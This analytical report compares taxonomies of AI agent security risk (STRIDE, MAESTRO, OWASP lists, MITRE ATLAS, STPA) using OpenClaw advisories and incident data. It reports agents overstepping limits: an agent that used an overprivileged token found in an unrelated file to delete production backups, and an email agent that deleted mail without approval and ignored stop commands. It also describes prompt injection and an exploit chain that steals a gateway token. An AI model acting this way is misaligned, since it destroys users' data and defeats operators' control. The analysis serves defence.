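| Gateway | The hub that authenticates and connects the other parts | 40 |
| Tool dispatch | The link from the model's decisions to file, process and browser tools | 40 |
| Channel input | Incoming messages from 15 platforms | 35 |
| Container boundary | The sandbox meant to confine the agent | 17 |
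| Plugins and skills | Add-ons, including those from other developers | 7 |
| Context window | Everything the model reads during a session | 5 |
| Host operating system | The user's own machine | 0 |
| Model provider | The connection to the company that supplies the model | 0 |
| Communication between agents | Messages from one agent to another | 0 |

An analyst with a diagram of the system could have found many of the flaws. In thirteen of the channel-input advisories, OpenClaw identified senders by something they could change. On the chat platform Nextcloud Talk, for example, each user has a permanent ID and a display name, and OpenClaw accepted a message if either was on its list of permitted senders. If "alice" was on the list, anyone who changed their display name to "alice" could give the agent instructions as Alice. An analyst checking for spoofing at the point where messages enter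 the system would be looking for this kind of flaw. OpenClaw's developers had tested the equivalent feature for Telegram, but only to confirm that a permitted username got through.

The command-policy flaws are harder to foresee. OpenClaw judged whether a command was safe by reading its text, but the shell does not always do what the text suggests. For example, the policy blocked one risky option of a sorting program by its full name, but the program also accepted an abbreviation. An architecture diagram would have shown an analyst that the command policy needed checking, but finding the flaw there took detailed knowledge of how shells work.

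An advisory count also doesn't measure all of the danger. Only 7 of the 190 advisories concern plugins, although Li and colleagues report that investigators eventually identified 1,184 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace.

### The 280 advisories that followed

By April the study's collection had grown from 190 advisories to 470. The 280 new ones provide a rough test of whether the study's list of surfaces anticipates later advisories, because the list was based on the first 190 and most of the new ones cannot have influenced it.

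Command policy, gateway, tool dispatch and channel input had the most advisories both in February and later. These four surfaces accounted for about 85% of the February advisories and about 80% of the later ones, compared with the 40% expected if advisories were spread evenly over all ten surfaces. A tester who concentrated on these four after February would therefore have covered the surfaces where most of the later advisories occurred.

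The order within the four changed, however. Command policy, which had ranked first with 24% of the advisories, made up 11% of the new ones. The repairs may have worked, or researchers may have run out of easy flaws to find there and moved on. We can't tell which from the counts alone.

The three surfaces with no advisories in February received six of the 280 later ones. This is the closest the study comes to showing that reasoning from the architecture can identify where advisories will appear before any do, because sorting past advisories could not have identified those surfaces. The success was small, since a list of only the seven surfaces that already had advisories would still have covered the other 274, or 98%.

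Rank agreement puts a number on the comparison. February has ties, so tied surfaces share the average of the places they occupy. Gateway and tool dispatch both get rank 2.5, and the three empty surfaces all get rank 9. With ties, the exact form of Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Here $r_j$ is surface $j$'s rank in February and $s_j$ its rank among the later advisories:

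$$\rho = \frac{\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)(s_j-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)^2 \,\sum_j (s_j-\bar s)^2}} = \frac{72.5}{\sqrt{80 \times 82.5}} \approx 0.89$$

Much of this agreement comes from the three surfaces that had no advisories in February and stayed at the bottom of the ranking. Without them, $\rho$ falls to about 0.72.

Even a coefficient of 0.89 is weak evidence for the taxonomy itself. The February ranking is a count of past advisories, not a forecast based on the architecture, so the coefficient mostly shows that flaws kept appearing in the same parts of one program. This is to be expected when the same researchers keep examining the same code and a hasty repair can itself contain a flaw. The pattern is useful to OpenClaw's maintainers, but it gives little reason to expect the same ranking in an agent with a different design.

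The categories also overlap in places. Suwansathit and colleagues discuss the same four prompt-injection advisories under the context window and again under a heading for model providers and communication between agents. Their discussion of tool dispatch includes the 17 sandbox flaws that belong to the container boundary. Li and colleagues instead divide OpenClaw into six categories, some based on location in the system (such as flaws specific to an operating system) and others on the kind of attack (such as prompt injection).

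Two other documents would allow a stricter test. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), the project's draft threat model dated 4 February, combines data-flow diagrams with a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Huang's *OpenClaw Threat Model* (2026) applied MAESTRO to OpenClaw's code on 20 February. Both came before most of the 470 advisories. Researchers could take each document as it stood on its date and check, for every later advisory, whether any entry would have led a tester to the faulty code. Huang's entries could do well because they cite parts of the code. The first one, prompt injection through messaging apps, is filed under the foundation-model layer but cites the folder that handles incoming messages.

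More OpenClaw advisories appeared after April. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found that OpenClaw accounted for 629 of the 10,492 advisories from 2026 that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September, more than any other project. Advisories leave out much of what goes wrong for users. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) used Reddit discussions to study operational failures and also examined 180 concrete security reports among OpenClaw's GitHub issues.

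### STRIDE categories turned into scanning rules

One experiment on OpenClaw comes much closer to satisfying the date rule. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew a data-flow diagram of the agent and marked three main trust boundaries: where user input enters, where the agent hands work to its tools, and where it connects to the network. At each boundary they asked what data an attacker could control, what privileged operation followed, and which component stood between the two. They took five categories of flaw from STRIDE, leaving out repudiation and including denial of service only when it was visible in the code.

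They turned the categories into rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that scan source code for suspicious patterns. They wrote the rules using 229 advisories from before 1 April 2026. After finalizing the rules, they collected 217 later advisories and ran the scanners once on the vulnerable code.

| Scanner | Recall with its standard rules | Recall with the new rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
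| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The rules succeeded in finding flaws that were unknown when the rules were written. Recall on the later advisories was within four percentage points of recall on the earlier ones.

It is less clear how much STRIDE contributed. Zhang and colleagues wrote the rules by studying code from the earlier advisories, and they did not test rules written from the same code without the five categories. The scoring was also generous, because a scanner got credit for an advisory if it flagged anything in a file that the repair later changed. A scanner that flagged every file would therefore achieve perfect recall, the same problem as with the "something goes wrong" list.

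A check on the full program suggests that the rules are too broad. They produced more than 3,000 warnings with each scanner, and a reviewer who examined 25 from each found only 3 correct in each sample, a precision of 12%. The samples are small, but a maintainer would have to read many false alarms.

The rules did best on flaws that follow a recognisable pattern in the code. Both scanners found 13 of 15 flaws in which a link inside a permitted folder led to a file outside it. They did much worse on incomplete blocklists, of which Semgrep found 6 of 16 and CodeQL 8, because a missing entry is hard to detect without knowing what the blocklist's author meant to block.

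### Sixty-two failures in four layers

The OpenClaw advisories cover one program and are almost by definition about attackers. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, studied a more varied set of 62 documented agent failures. Of these, 35 came from the AI Incident Database and nearly all the rest from companies' own accounts and researchers' disclosures. The framework divides an organisation's use of agents into four layers by scale: the single agent, groups of interacting agents, people supervising agents, and the operation of a whole fleet.

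Each incident received one primary layer and, where others contributed, secondary ones:

| Layer | Primary layer | Primary or secondary |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52 (84%) | 85% |
| Groups of agents | 7 (11%) | 27% |
| Human supervision | 2 (3%) | 69% |
| Fleet operations | 1 (2%) | 79% |

Telukunta and colleagues predicted that a material share of failures would belong primarily to groups of agents or human supervision. Only 15% did, and they report that their prediction failed.

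The 84% largely results from the coding rule. The rule assigns each incident to the earliest layer that would have interrupted the failure if it had worked properly, and the single-agent layer comes first. The Replit deletion, for example, would go to the single-agent layer because tighter limits on the agent's permissions could have prevented it, even though a separate production database, which is a matter of fleet operations, would also have protected the data.

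This result depends on the assignment rule. If each incident were assigned to the last layer recorded for it instead of the earliest, fleet operations would have 49 of the 62 incidents (79%) instead of one. The 84% does show that, in most of these cases, the coders judged that better controls on the individual agent could have stopped the failure.

The other headline figure is that 51 of the 62 incidents (82%) involved more than one layer. To judge how far to trust it, one has to look at how consistently the coders worked. They were language models, and the first author settled their disagreements. Agreement is given as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

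$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. When one model coded all 363 candidate incidents twice, with differently worded instructions, $\kappa$ was 0.83. When a model from another company did the coding with the original instructions, $\kappa$ between the two models was 0.643. The second figure is the better guide to the coding's reliability, since a model that miscodes an incident once is likely to miscode it again.

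The two models agreed on 331 of the 363 candidates, or 91%. Kappa is much lower because most candidates did not qualify for the study, so two coders who usually answered "exclude" would agree about 75% of the time by chance. They disagreed mostly about whether the system counted as an agent, not which layer had failed.

The 82% depends on the secondary layers, which neither kappa covers. The two models' answers for those layers overlapped by only 0.173 on average, where 1 means they named the same layers and 0 means they had none in common. Two coders can agree that a failure had several causes and still disagree about which, so the 82% may be reasonably reliable. The shares for particular layers, such as the 69% for human supervision, are much less reliable.

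### A chain of small flaws

OpenClaw's code provides firmer evidence that serious failures cross component boundaries. Suwansathit and colleagues reconstruct an attack that combines three flaws, each with its own repair:

1. The part of OpenClaw that sends messages would connect to any gateway address it was given.
2. The agent's tools accepted such an address too, and the connection carried the gateway's access token. An attacker who got the agent to connect to a hostile address would receive the token.
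3. Anyone with the token could rewrite the list of approved commands and then run whatever they liked on the user's computer.

The advisories rated each of these three flaws moderate or high rather than critical, but together they lead from a single tool call by the model to full control of the machine. An analyst who examined each component separately might have found all three and still given them low priority for repair. Each flaw rested on an assumption that was reasonable enough for that component, for instance that an operator who may run commands may also change the rules for running them.

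STRIDE and MAESTRO allow an analyst to follow an attack from one component to the next, and MAESTRO has a step for it, but the number of possible routes makes this difficult. Ten components can be inspected one by one, but they form 90 ordered pairs and 720 ordered sequences of three. Most of those sequences are impossible or harmless, and a list of components doesn't help the analyst pick out the ones that matter. Suwansathit and colleagues add a second dimension to their taxonomy, the stages of an attack from first access to final damage. This shows at which stages each surface could be involved, but the analyst still has to put the sequence together.

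### Authorised actions that are wrong

Failures with no attacker are even harder to find with this method. Suppose the office assistant misunderstands a request to tidy up old entries and deletes the customer records. The data-flow diagram has an arrow from the assistant to the database, and the deletion uses that connection as designed. Nobody has impersonated anyone or gained extra rights. An analyst could call the result tampering or denial of service, but those terms suggest an intruder, when the assistant caused the damage by misunderstanding a request.

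The trust boundaries can make this problem worse. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) applied STRIDE to a healthcare system and drew eight trust boundaries. It treated data flows that crossed a boundary as possible attack routes and assumed that flows inside one were secure. If the company draws one boundary around all its internal systems, the assistant and the database are on the same side, and nobody examines the data flow between them.

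MAESTRO does better in principle, because Huang names unpredictable agents and misaligned goals as gaps in the older methods. But most of the threats listed in its seven layers are the work of attackers. The entry for tool misuse, for example, describes agents "being manipulated" into using their tools in unintended ways. A few entries, such as bias in a security agent, need no attacker, but none describes an uncompromised agent that makes a destructive mistake with a permission it legitimately holds. The later playbook does have an entry for an agent that departs from its intended behaviour, but that entry comes from OWASP's list of threats, not from the layers.

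A better diagram would treat the model as an untrusted source and draw a boundary around it, so that every command the model issues crosses the boundary and has to be examined. Zhang and colleagues do this when they include data that the model controls among the inputs that could reach the shell or the file system. For the office assistant, the analyst would then ask whether its database account needs the right to delete. If it doesn't, the company can remove that right.

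That remedy works only for permissions the agent can do without. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent that disclosed its user's clinic appointment. The agent needed access to both the calendar and email to do its job. An analyst could examine the calendar, the mail account and the connection between them without finding anything to repair, because the harm came from what the agent put in the message.

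## Threat-based taxonomies and the incident counts

A threat-based taxonomy doesn't require a diagram of the system, so a company can apply someone else's list of attacks to its own agent the same day. The list's usefulness then depends on how its compilers chose and ranked the attacks. In August 2026, OWASP, which publishes the best-known lists, compared one of its AI rankings with incident records for the first time, and the two had different top risks.

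### How experts compile attack lists

Compilers of threat-based taxonomies typically ask specialists to nominate threats, then rank the threats by vote or review and collect cases to illustrate the result. OWASP (2025) says its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published on 9 December 2025, took more than a year of work, with contributions from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology suppliers. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, the review board included people from Cisco, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and NIST, the US standards institute.

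OWASP also has an older list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built on large language models. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the first edition appeared. The LLM list deals with a model as one component of an application, while the agentic list deals with a model that uses tools, keeps a memory and causes effects elsewhere. The company needs both lists because the office assistant fits both descriptions.

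Collecting cases involves judgment, as voting does, because the collector decides what counts as a case. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset that maps its entries to the OWASP lists, accepts breaches, vulnerability disclosures, researchers' demonstrations and detailed findings from security tests. It also has an entry for each probe in garak, a program that tests language models for weaknesses. A probe is an attack that somebody could try, so the number of entries is not a count of things that went wrong.

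CyberSaint reports that testers now use OWASP's category codes to define the scope of their work, and that companies match each category to safeguards. Testers may therefore not check for a danger that isn't on the list.

### The ten categories for agents

The definitions below combine CyberSaint's descriptions with the rules that Kumar and colleagues use to match incidents to the list. The last column applies each category to the office assistant.

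| Category | Plain definition | A test for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Content that the agent reads redirects it to an attacker's purpose | Email it hidden text that asks for the payroll file |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a tool it is allowed to use in a harmful way | Ask it to "tidy up old entries" in a copy of the database |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits the agent's credentials or the rights it inherits | See whether a junior employee can use it to open a manager's files |
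| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside add-on, model, package or data source is hostile or compromised | Check who controls each MCP add-on and who can change it |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Text becomes running code where it should not | Put a shell command in a file name and ask for a list of files |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False information enters a store that the agent later relies on | Plant a false company policy in a shared folder and ask about it later |
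| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None until the assistant works with another agent |
| 8. Cascading failures | A fault spreads to other agents, sessions or systems | Enter a wrong figure and follow it through the automated reports |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A person relies on misleading or wrong output and takes the harmful action | See whether staff approve a harmful command with a harmless description |
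| 10. Rogue agents | The agent acts harmfully outside its intended function or authority | Forbid all changes, then set a task that a change would make easier |

Nine of the ten categories give the company something to test, which is good for a short list, but some are more specific than others. "Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities" directs a tester to the add-ons, while "Rogue agents" doesn't indicate where to look. The table's test for "Rogue agents" is much easier to think of after reading about the Replit deletion.

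It is also unclear how many categories require an attacker. CyberSaint describes tool misuse as the result of deceptive input or poisoned tool descriptions, which excludes mistakes by an agent nobody has tampered with. Kumar and colleagues' rule requires only that the agent use a legitimate tool unsafely, within its granted privileges. The calendar agent that told coworkers about its user's clinic appointment fits the rule but not CyberSaint's description. For cascading failures, CyberSaint similarly refers to a compromised decision, while the registry's rule covers any fault. The rule for human-agent trust covers output that is merely incorrect.

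The broader definitions include failures that involve no attacker, which is sensible in a scheme for sorting incidents, but they help much less in anticipating incidents. The calendar agent's developer could have read "uses a legitimate tool unsafely" and still have had no reason to think about medical appointments.

Test suites can be narrower still. InjecAgent, a public set of tests for agents, combines 17 tools with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases, and every case places an attacker's instruction in a tool's response. An agent that passes them all could still delete a database unprompted because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the suite doesn't test for failures that involve no attacker.

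### Attackers' steps in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, breaks attacks on AI into steps. Nguyen and colleagues note that it is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one step, such as getting into a system or getting data out of it. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, such as prompt injection. Case studies trace documented attacks through the steps.

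Described this way, EchoLeak has four steps. The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, Copilot retrieves the email while answering a user's question, Copilot follows the instructions, and data leaves the company. OWASP's agentic list could put all four under agent goal hijack. The separate steps are more useful to a defender than the single category, because blocking any one of them can stop the attack. They would also help an analyst describe the chain of three OpenClaw flaws, which were most dangerous in combination.

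However, ATLAS has no natural place for accidents such as the Replit deletion, because its tactics are attackers' aims and the deletion had no attacker. The Agent Incident Registry requires OWASP codes but makes links to ATLAS optional. The ATLAS case studies do not count as evidence of foresight under the date rule, because each describes an attack that someone had already carried out or demonstrated.

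### Why every record fits the agentic list

The registry's 964 OWASP codes cover all 451 in-scope records. Kumar and colleagues use the list as a searchable index and do not treat this coverage as validation of it. Several reasons support this choice.

The coverage figure depends partly on which records are included. It excludes 36 records as out of scope, most of them failures of perception or planning in systems that don't use generative AI. That's reasonable, because OWASP wrote the list for software agents. Including them would lower coverage to 451 out of 487, or 93%.

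Coverage is also complete because rules filled the gaps. Of the 451 records, 271 kept at least one code that a curator had assigned earlier, and 5 have codes from explicit exceptions. The other 175 (39%) have only codes that a rule supplied, mostly from the registry's own fields. For instance, a rule can add the supply-chain code if a record already lists a malicious component as the starting point. For these 175 records, complete coverage mainly means that Kumar and colleagues could translate their own vocabulary into OWASP's.

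The registry classifies the starting point of 113 records as "other", and at most 36 of those can be out of scope. So at least 77 records received an OWASP code even though their starting point fits none of the registry's specific types. Some of those codes may be sound, since a category such as unexpected code execution describes what happened rather than how it began.

Overlap also makes high coverage easy to reach. More than one code applies to 350 of the records. Suppose a coder ignored the incidents altogether and assigned each of the ten codes at random, with a probability of 0.214 to match the registry's average of 2.14 codes per record. The expected coverage would be

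$$1 - (1 - 0.214)^{10} \approx 0.91$$

Codes assigned at random would therefore cover about 91% of the records. Kumar and colleagues' assignments are surely far more accurate than random ones, but the coverage figure can't show that.

A proper test would need at least two people to code the same incidents independently, using OWASP's wording and allowing "none of these" as an answer. The incidents would have to be later than 9 December 2025. The coders would soon disagree about cases like the Replit deletion, which fits both tool misuse and rogue agents. Their rate of agreement would be more informative than the share of incidents they could assign to a category.

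### The vote and the records behind the 2026 LLM list

OWASP published the 2026 edition of its LLM list in early August. As before, hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks matter most. This time the project also gathered 7,714 records and built classifiers to sort them by risk; 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort. The vote made up three quarters of the final ranking and the records one quarter.

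| Risk | Plain definition | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Untrusted content changes what the model does | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The model reveals confidential data | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | An outside model, dataset or add-on is compromised | 3 | 4 |
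| Data and model poisoning | Someone manipulates the data that shapes the model | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or blocks the service | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | People or software act on wrong output | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | The model's hidden instructions or tool descriptions leak | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | A document-retrieval system leaks data or supplies poisoned documents | 8 | 9 |
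| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

Rank agreement between the two editions is 1 − 348/990, or about 0.65. A company that set its priorities by the 2025 order would have to change them considerably. A lower rank doesn't mean a smaller danger, though. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that improper output handling fell in the ranking because the risks above it had become more urgent.

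Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would not have made the top ten on the records alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the widest gap on the list was for misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom even though it ranked near the top in the records.

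The vote and the records agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, but it isn't clear which match was closer. In OWASP (2026), the release that promoted the new edition, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity picks excessive agency. Invicti calls sensitive information disclosure the best match in one place and excessive agency the best match in another. Neither Invicti nor ReversingLabs gives the counts for individual risks needed to settle the question.

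The weighting strongly favours the vote. Suppose each risk $j$ has a vote score $v_j$ and a record score $d_j$, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and

$$\text{score}_j = 0.75\,v_j + 0.25\,d_j$$

A risk with the highest possible vote and no records scores 0.75. The risk with the most records needs more than two thirds of the maximum vote to score higher. Records can therefore change the order of risks with similar votes, but they can't easily move a risk above one with a much higher vote.

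OWASP probably did not average simple ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best on the records, so its weighted average rank would have been at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If sensitive information disclosure came second on both, it would have averaged 2 and taken first place. Either the size of prompt injection's lead in the vote counted, or the project used some other adjustment.

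ReversingLabs reports that the project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgement. This caution seems justified. The project left out 1,075 records for lack of detail, and reports of some kinds of failure may lack detail more often than others. OWASP calls the records "real-world AI security incidents", but they came from vulnerability databases as well as a database of AI harms, so an unknown share of the 7,714 are vulnerability disclosures and not incidents in the sense used here. As with the Agent Incident Registry, a different mix of sources could have produced a different ranking.

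### Why prompt injection has so few records

OWASP's explanation is that defences work. Infosecurity Magazine quotes its report: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." EchoLeak shows how this could happen, since Microsoft fixed it before it had any known victim. Successful injections may also go unreported at companies that limit what a deceived agent can reach, because the damage is too small.

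But supporters of any highly ranked risk could explain a low count in the same way. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet sensitive information disclosure has enough recorded incidents to stay on the list. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If so, better detection can't be the main reason for the low count, and limits on what agents can reach would have to explain most of it.

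The source of the records is another problem for OWASP's explanation. Defences reduce successful attacks, but a vulnerability database also lists flaws that have harmed nobody, such as EchoLeak, which has a CVE entry. If many people are working on prompt injection, they should be finding and publishing more of these flaws.

A rival explanation is that experts overrate ingenious attacks. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the software security company Mend.io, comes close to this view. It argues that practitioners are used to thinking about attackers, whereas many recorded failures happened because a model was wrong and something downstream relied on its output. Mend.io calls these the most expensive failures, though a ranking by number of records doesn't measure cost. Professional interests could also play a part. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, points out that Wilson,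 who co-led the 2026 edition, is chief AI officer of Exabeam, a security company. People whose job is to stop attackers will naturally have attackers in mind, though that doesn't make the vote wrong.

Prompt injection may also be common in the records under other names. In a 2024 interview that Malware News reposted, Wilson said some CVE descriptions were poorly suited to recording the risks of language models. Prompt injection is a way of causing harm, and the harm is often a leak or an unauthorised action. A classifier that had to choose one category for EchoLeak could reasonably choose sensitive information disclosure. If it regularly made such choices, prompt injection would have a low count even if it caused a large share of the leaks.

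The three explanations concern different parts of the count. For prompt injection, the earlier formula for recorded incidents becomes

$$R = N \times a \times s \times q$$

where $N$ is still the number of tasks, $a$ is the chance that a task involves an attempted injection, $s$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and $q$ is the chance that a success ends up in a public record labelled as prompt injection. OWASP's explanation is that defences keep $s$ low. If experts overrate the attack, $a$ may be low because few attackers bother with it. If the records hide it, $q$ is low. (Flaws that researchers publish without an attack would need a separate term.) The explanations lead to different predictions:

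| Evidence to collect | Defences work | Experts overrate the attack | Records hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in companies' security logs | Many, mostly blocked | Few | Many, with more successes than the public count |
| Harm at companies with weak defences | Much more than at well-defended ones | Little at either | More than the public count at both |
| Causes of incidents filed as data leaks | Few injections | Few injections | Many injections |

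The last row would be the easiest to check. Two coders could take a random sample of records filed as leaks and unauthorised actions, read the original sources, and note every cause rather than a single category. The security logs would be harder to get, but a researcher could instead set up a decoy agent with a public email address and count how many strangers try to inject instructions.

Invicti describes new forms of prompt injection, with instructions hidden in images, audio and video, as viable and mostly undefended. If defences explain the low count for prompt injection, agents that process images and audio should have more incidents for the same amount of use than agents that process only text. If such incidents are rare, that would support the view that attackers aren't very interested, provided that investigators could recognise an injection in an image.

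No one has collected this evidence yet, but mislabelling probably explains at least part of the low count, because it would lower the count even for flaws that nobody exploited. The other explanations could also be partly right. A low count also wouldn't make the vote a mistake. The count gives every incident the same weight, whether it is a chatbot's wrong answer or an attack that exposes a whole company's email, and practitioners may reasonably rank such an attack first even if it is rare.

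Misinformation matters more for agents than the name suggests. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent report, so that an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. If the assistant had permission to change the live system, it might have "repaired" the flaw as well. This kind of failure doesn't require an attacker, and the practitioners' low ranking of misinformation suggests that a vote among security specialists can underrate it.

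The company with the office assistant can act without deciding which explanation is right. The 2026 edition recommends that developers assume the model will be fooled and limit the consequences. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of the whole database, a breach becomes "a log entry". The same limit would contain the damage if the assistant misunderstood a request. The excessive agency category leads most directly to this precaution, because testing for it means comparing the assistant's permissions with what its tasks require.

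### Scores against a machine-generated list

Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks against their 193 threats, and OWASP's agentic security work scored highest, at 65.3%. Their abstract also states that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category of threat, which is hard to reconcile with that score.

If coverage means the share of threats that a framework addresses, the overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for the nine categories. With $m_c$ threats in category $c$,

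$$\text{overall coverage} = \sum_{c=1}^{9} \frac{m_c}{193}\,\text{coverage}_c \;\le\; \max_c\, \text{coverage}_c$$

OWASP averaged 65.3% across the categories, so in at least one of them it must have reached 65.3% or more, which is a clear majority.

The scoring method may explain this. Each framework received a score on a three-point scale for every threat, and Nguyen and colleagues expected an average of at least 2. If the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3, then 65.3% corresponds to an average of 1.96. OWASP could then have fallen below 2 in every category if its scores were fairly even. On this scale, however, a framework that addressed none of the threats would still score 33%. OWASP's 1.96 would be 48% of the way from 1 to 3, so its coverage would be slightly less than half, not two thirds.

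Even with a clearer scale, the 193 threats would be a poor test of frameworks for most agents. Nguyen and colleagues used a generative model to produce about 1,700 candidate threats from detailed descriptions of multi-agent systems, and their prompts required an explanation of how each threat differed from the known risks of single models. They aimed to find new dangers, so a framework that concentrates on the common failures of a single office assistant would score lower.

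The list is more useful as a source of tests. In one entry, an approval system lets a request go ahead if nobody answers within two hours, so an attacker submits a dangerous request on a Friday and it runs before anyone reviews it on Monday. A tester can check the office assistant's approval prompt for this flaw in a few minutes, whether or not the attack has ever happened.

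## Hazard-based analysis and failures with no attacker

The office assistant could delete the customer records even if every email it reads is genuine and every employee means well. A list of attacks would be little help here, and the deletion would look like normal database use on an architecture diagram. In a hazard-based analysis, analysts start from the missing records and only then consider whether the cause was an attacker, a vague request or the assistant's own mistake.

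The usual method of hazard analysis for complex systems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers already use it for aircraft, cars and railways, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* recommends it to AI companies. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, so an analyst can find dangers in a system where no part has broken.

### Working back from the deleted records

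*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps. In the first, the company names the losses it will not accept. For the assistant, these include the permanent loss of customer records and a fine for keeping personal data that a customer has asked the company to erase. The analyst then looks for hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss when other conditions are at their worst. "Records the company needs are missing from the live database" is a hazard because the records are permanently lost if the backup fails too.

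Carlucci and colleagues write three safety constraints for each hazard: one to prevent the dangerous state, one to detect it and get out of it, and one to recover after a loss. The company might limit which records the assistant can delete, raise an alarm when the number of customers suddenly drops, and keep a copy of the database that the assistant can't reach.

In the second step, the analyst diagrams the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. The database administrator sets the assistant's permissions. The employee gives it tasks, approves some of its actions and can tell it to stop. The assistant sends commands to the database, which returns row counts and error messages. The analyst also notes each controller's process model, meaning the information it has about the thing it controls. For the assistant, that includes which database it is connected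 to and which customers count as inactive.

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for situations in which it would be unsafe. There are four forms to check:

| Form | Unsafe control action for "delete records" |
|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant leaves a former customer's records in place after a valid request to erase them |
| Wrongly given | The assistant deletes current customers when an employee asks it to tidy up old entries |
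| Mistimed or out of order | The assistant deletes records before it has finished copying them to the archive |
| Wrongly prolonged or cut short | The assistant keeps deleting after the employee tells it to stop, or stops halfway and leaves orders with no customer attached |

The first row matters because a company that addressed only the other three by blocking all deletions could no longer erase data when the law required it.

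The fourth step is to find causal scenarios, which explain how the hazard could come about. The analyst goes round the control loop and asks what could go wrong at each point:

| Point in the control loop | Scenario |
|---|---|
| The information is correct, but the decision is wrong | By "old entries" the employee means duplicates, but the assistant selects everyone who has not ordered this year |
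| The information is wrong, late or missing | The assistant's connection is labelled "test" but leads to the live database |
| The command is right, but something goes wrong on the way | The assistant sends a deletion meant for the test database, and a faulty connection program passes it to the live one |
| The command arrives, but the database responds unexpectedly | Deleting a duplicate customer automatically deletes that customer's invoices |

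The first two scenarios explain why the assistant would give an unsafe command. The command was sound in the other two, so a better model would not have helped. All four are specific enough to test in an afternoon, and each has its own remedy. The assistant could address the first by showing the employee a list of the customers it is about to delete, and the company could address the last by trying the deletion on a copy of the database.

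### Recorded deletions and what saved the data

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes two similar cases that affected real users in the first half of 2026. In February, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club destroyed the production database and its automatic snapshots because it relied on an out-of-date record of the infrastructure. In April, an agent at PocketOS ran into a credential problem during a test task, found a token with far too much authority in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the volume that held both the production database and its backups.

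In another case, an OpenClaw agent began deleting a Meta alignment director's emails without approval. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), she attributed this to the agent losing her instruction to wait when it summarised its conversation history. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adds that the agent ignored repeated commands to stop. It had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the process.

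STPA can classify each of these failures. The DataTalks.Club agent had wrong information, and the email agent continued for too long. Under the date rule, this fit does not count as evidence of foresight, because the incidents came first.

The two database cases do support the constraint about recovery. Both companies recovered their data from copies that the hosting provider held and the agent could not reach. Kaya and colleagues tested this layer in 9,468 trials, giving six small open-weight models tasks containing hazards on nine database systems and checking whether rows marked as under legal hold were permanently lost. With default settings, rows were lost in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite and in none of the 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. The models differed about as much, with loss rates from 3.0% to 16.8%.

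The MySQL figure is probably too high for a normal installation, because the researchers had cleared a change log that might have restored the data. In 215 of the 392 trials with a loss, only a backup copy of the orders table was lost. Most of these losses came from one task, which told the agent to remove everything the application didn't use, and the list of things in use left out the backup. The agent did more or less what the user asked, so a search for disobedient or hijacked agents would not have found the problem.

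Limiting permissions helped only partly. Kaya and colleagues followed the vendors' advice on restricting accounts, which generally stopped agents from dropping whole tables and so protected the backup copy. On four of the systems, though, the loss of original rows hardly changed, because the agents could still delete individual rows, and some did so after reading an instruction hidden in the data. If the office assistant's job includes deleting old entries, the company can't remove that right and will have to rely on the other constraints.

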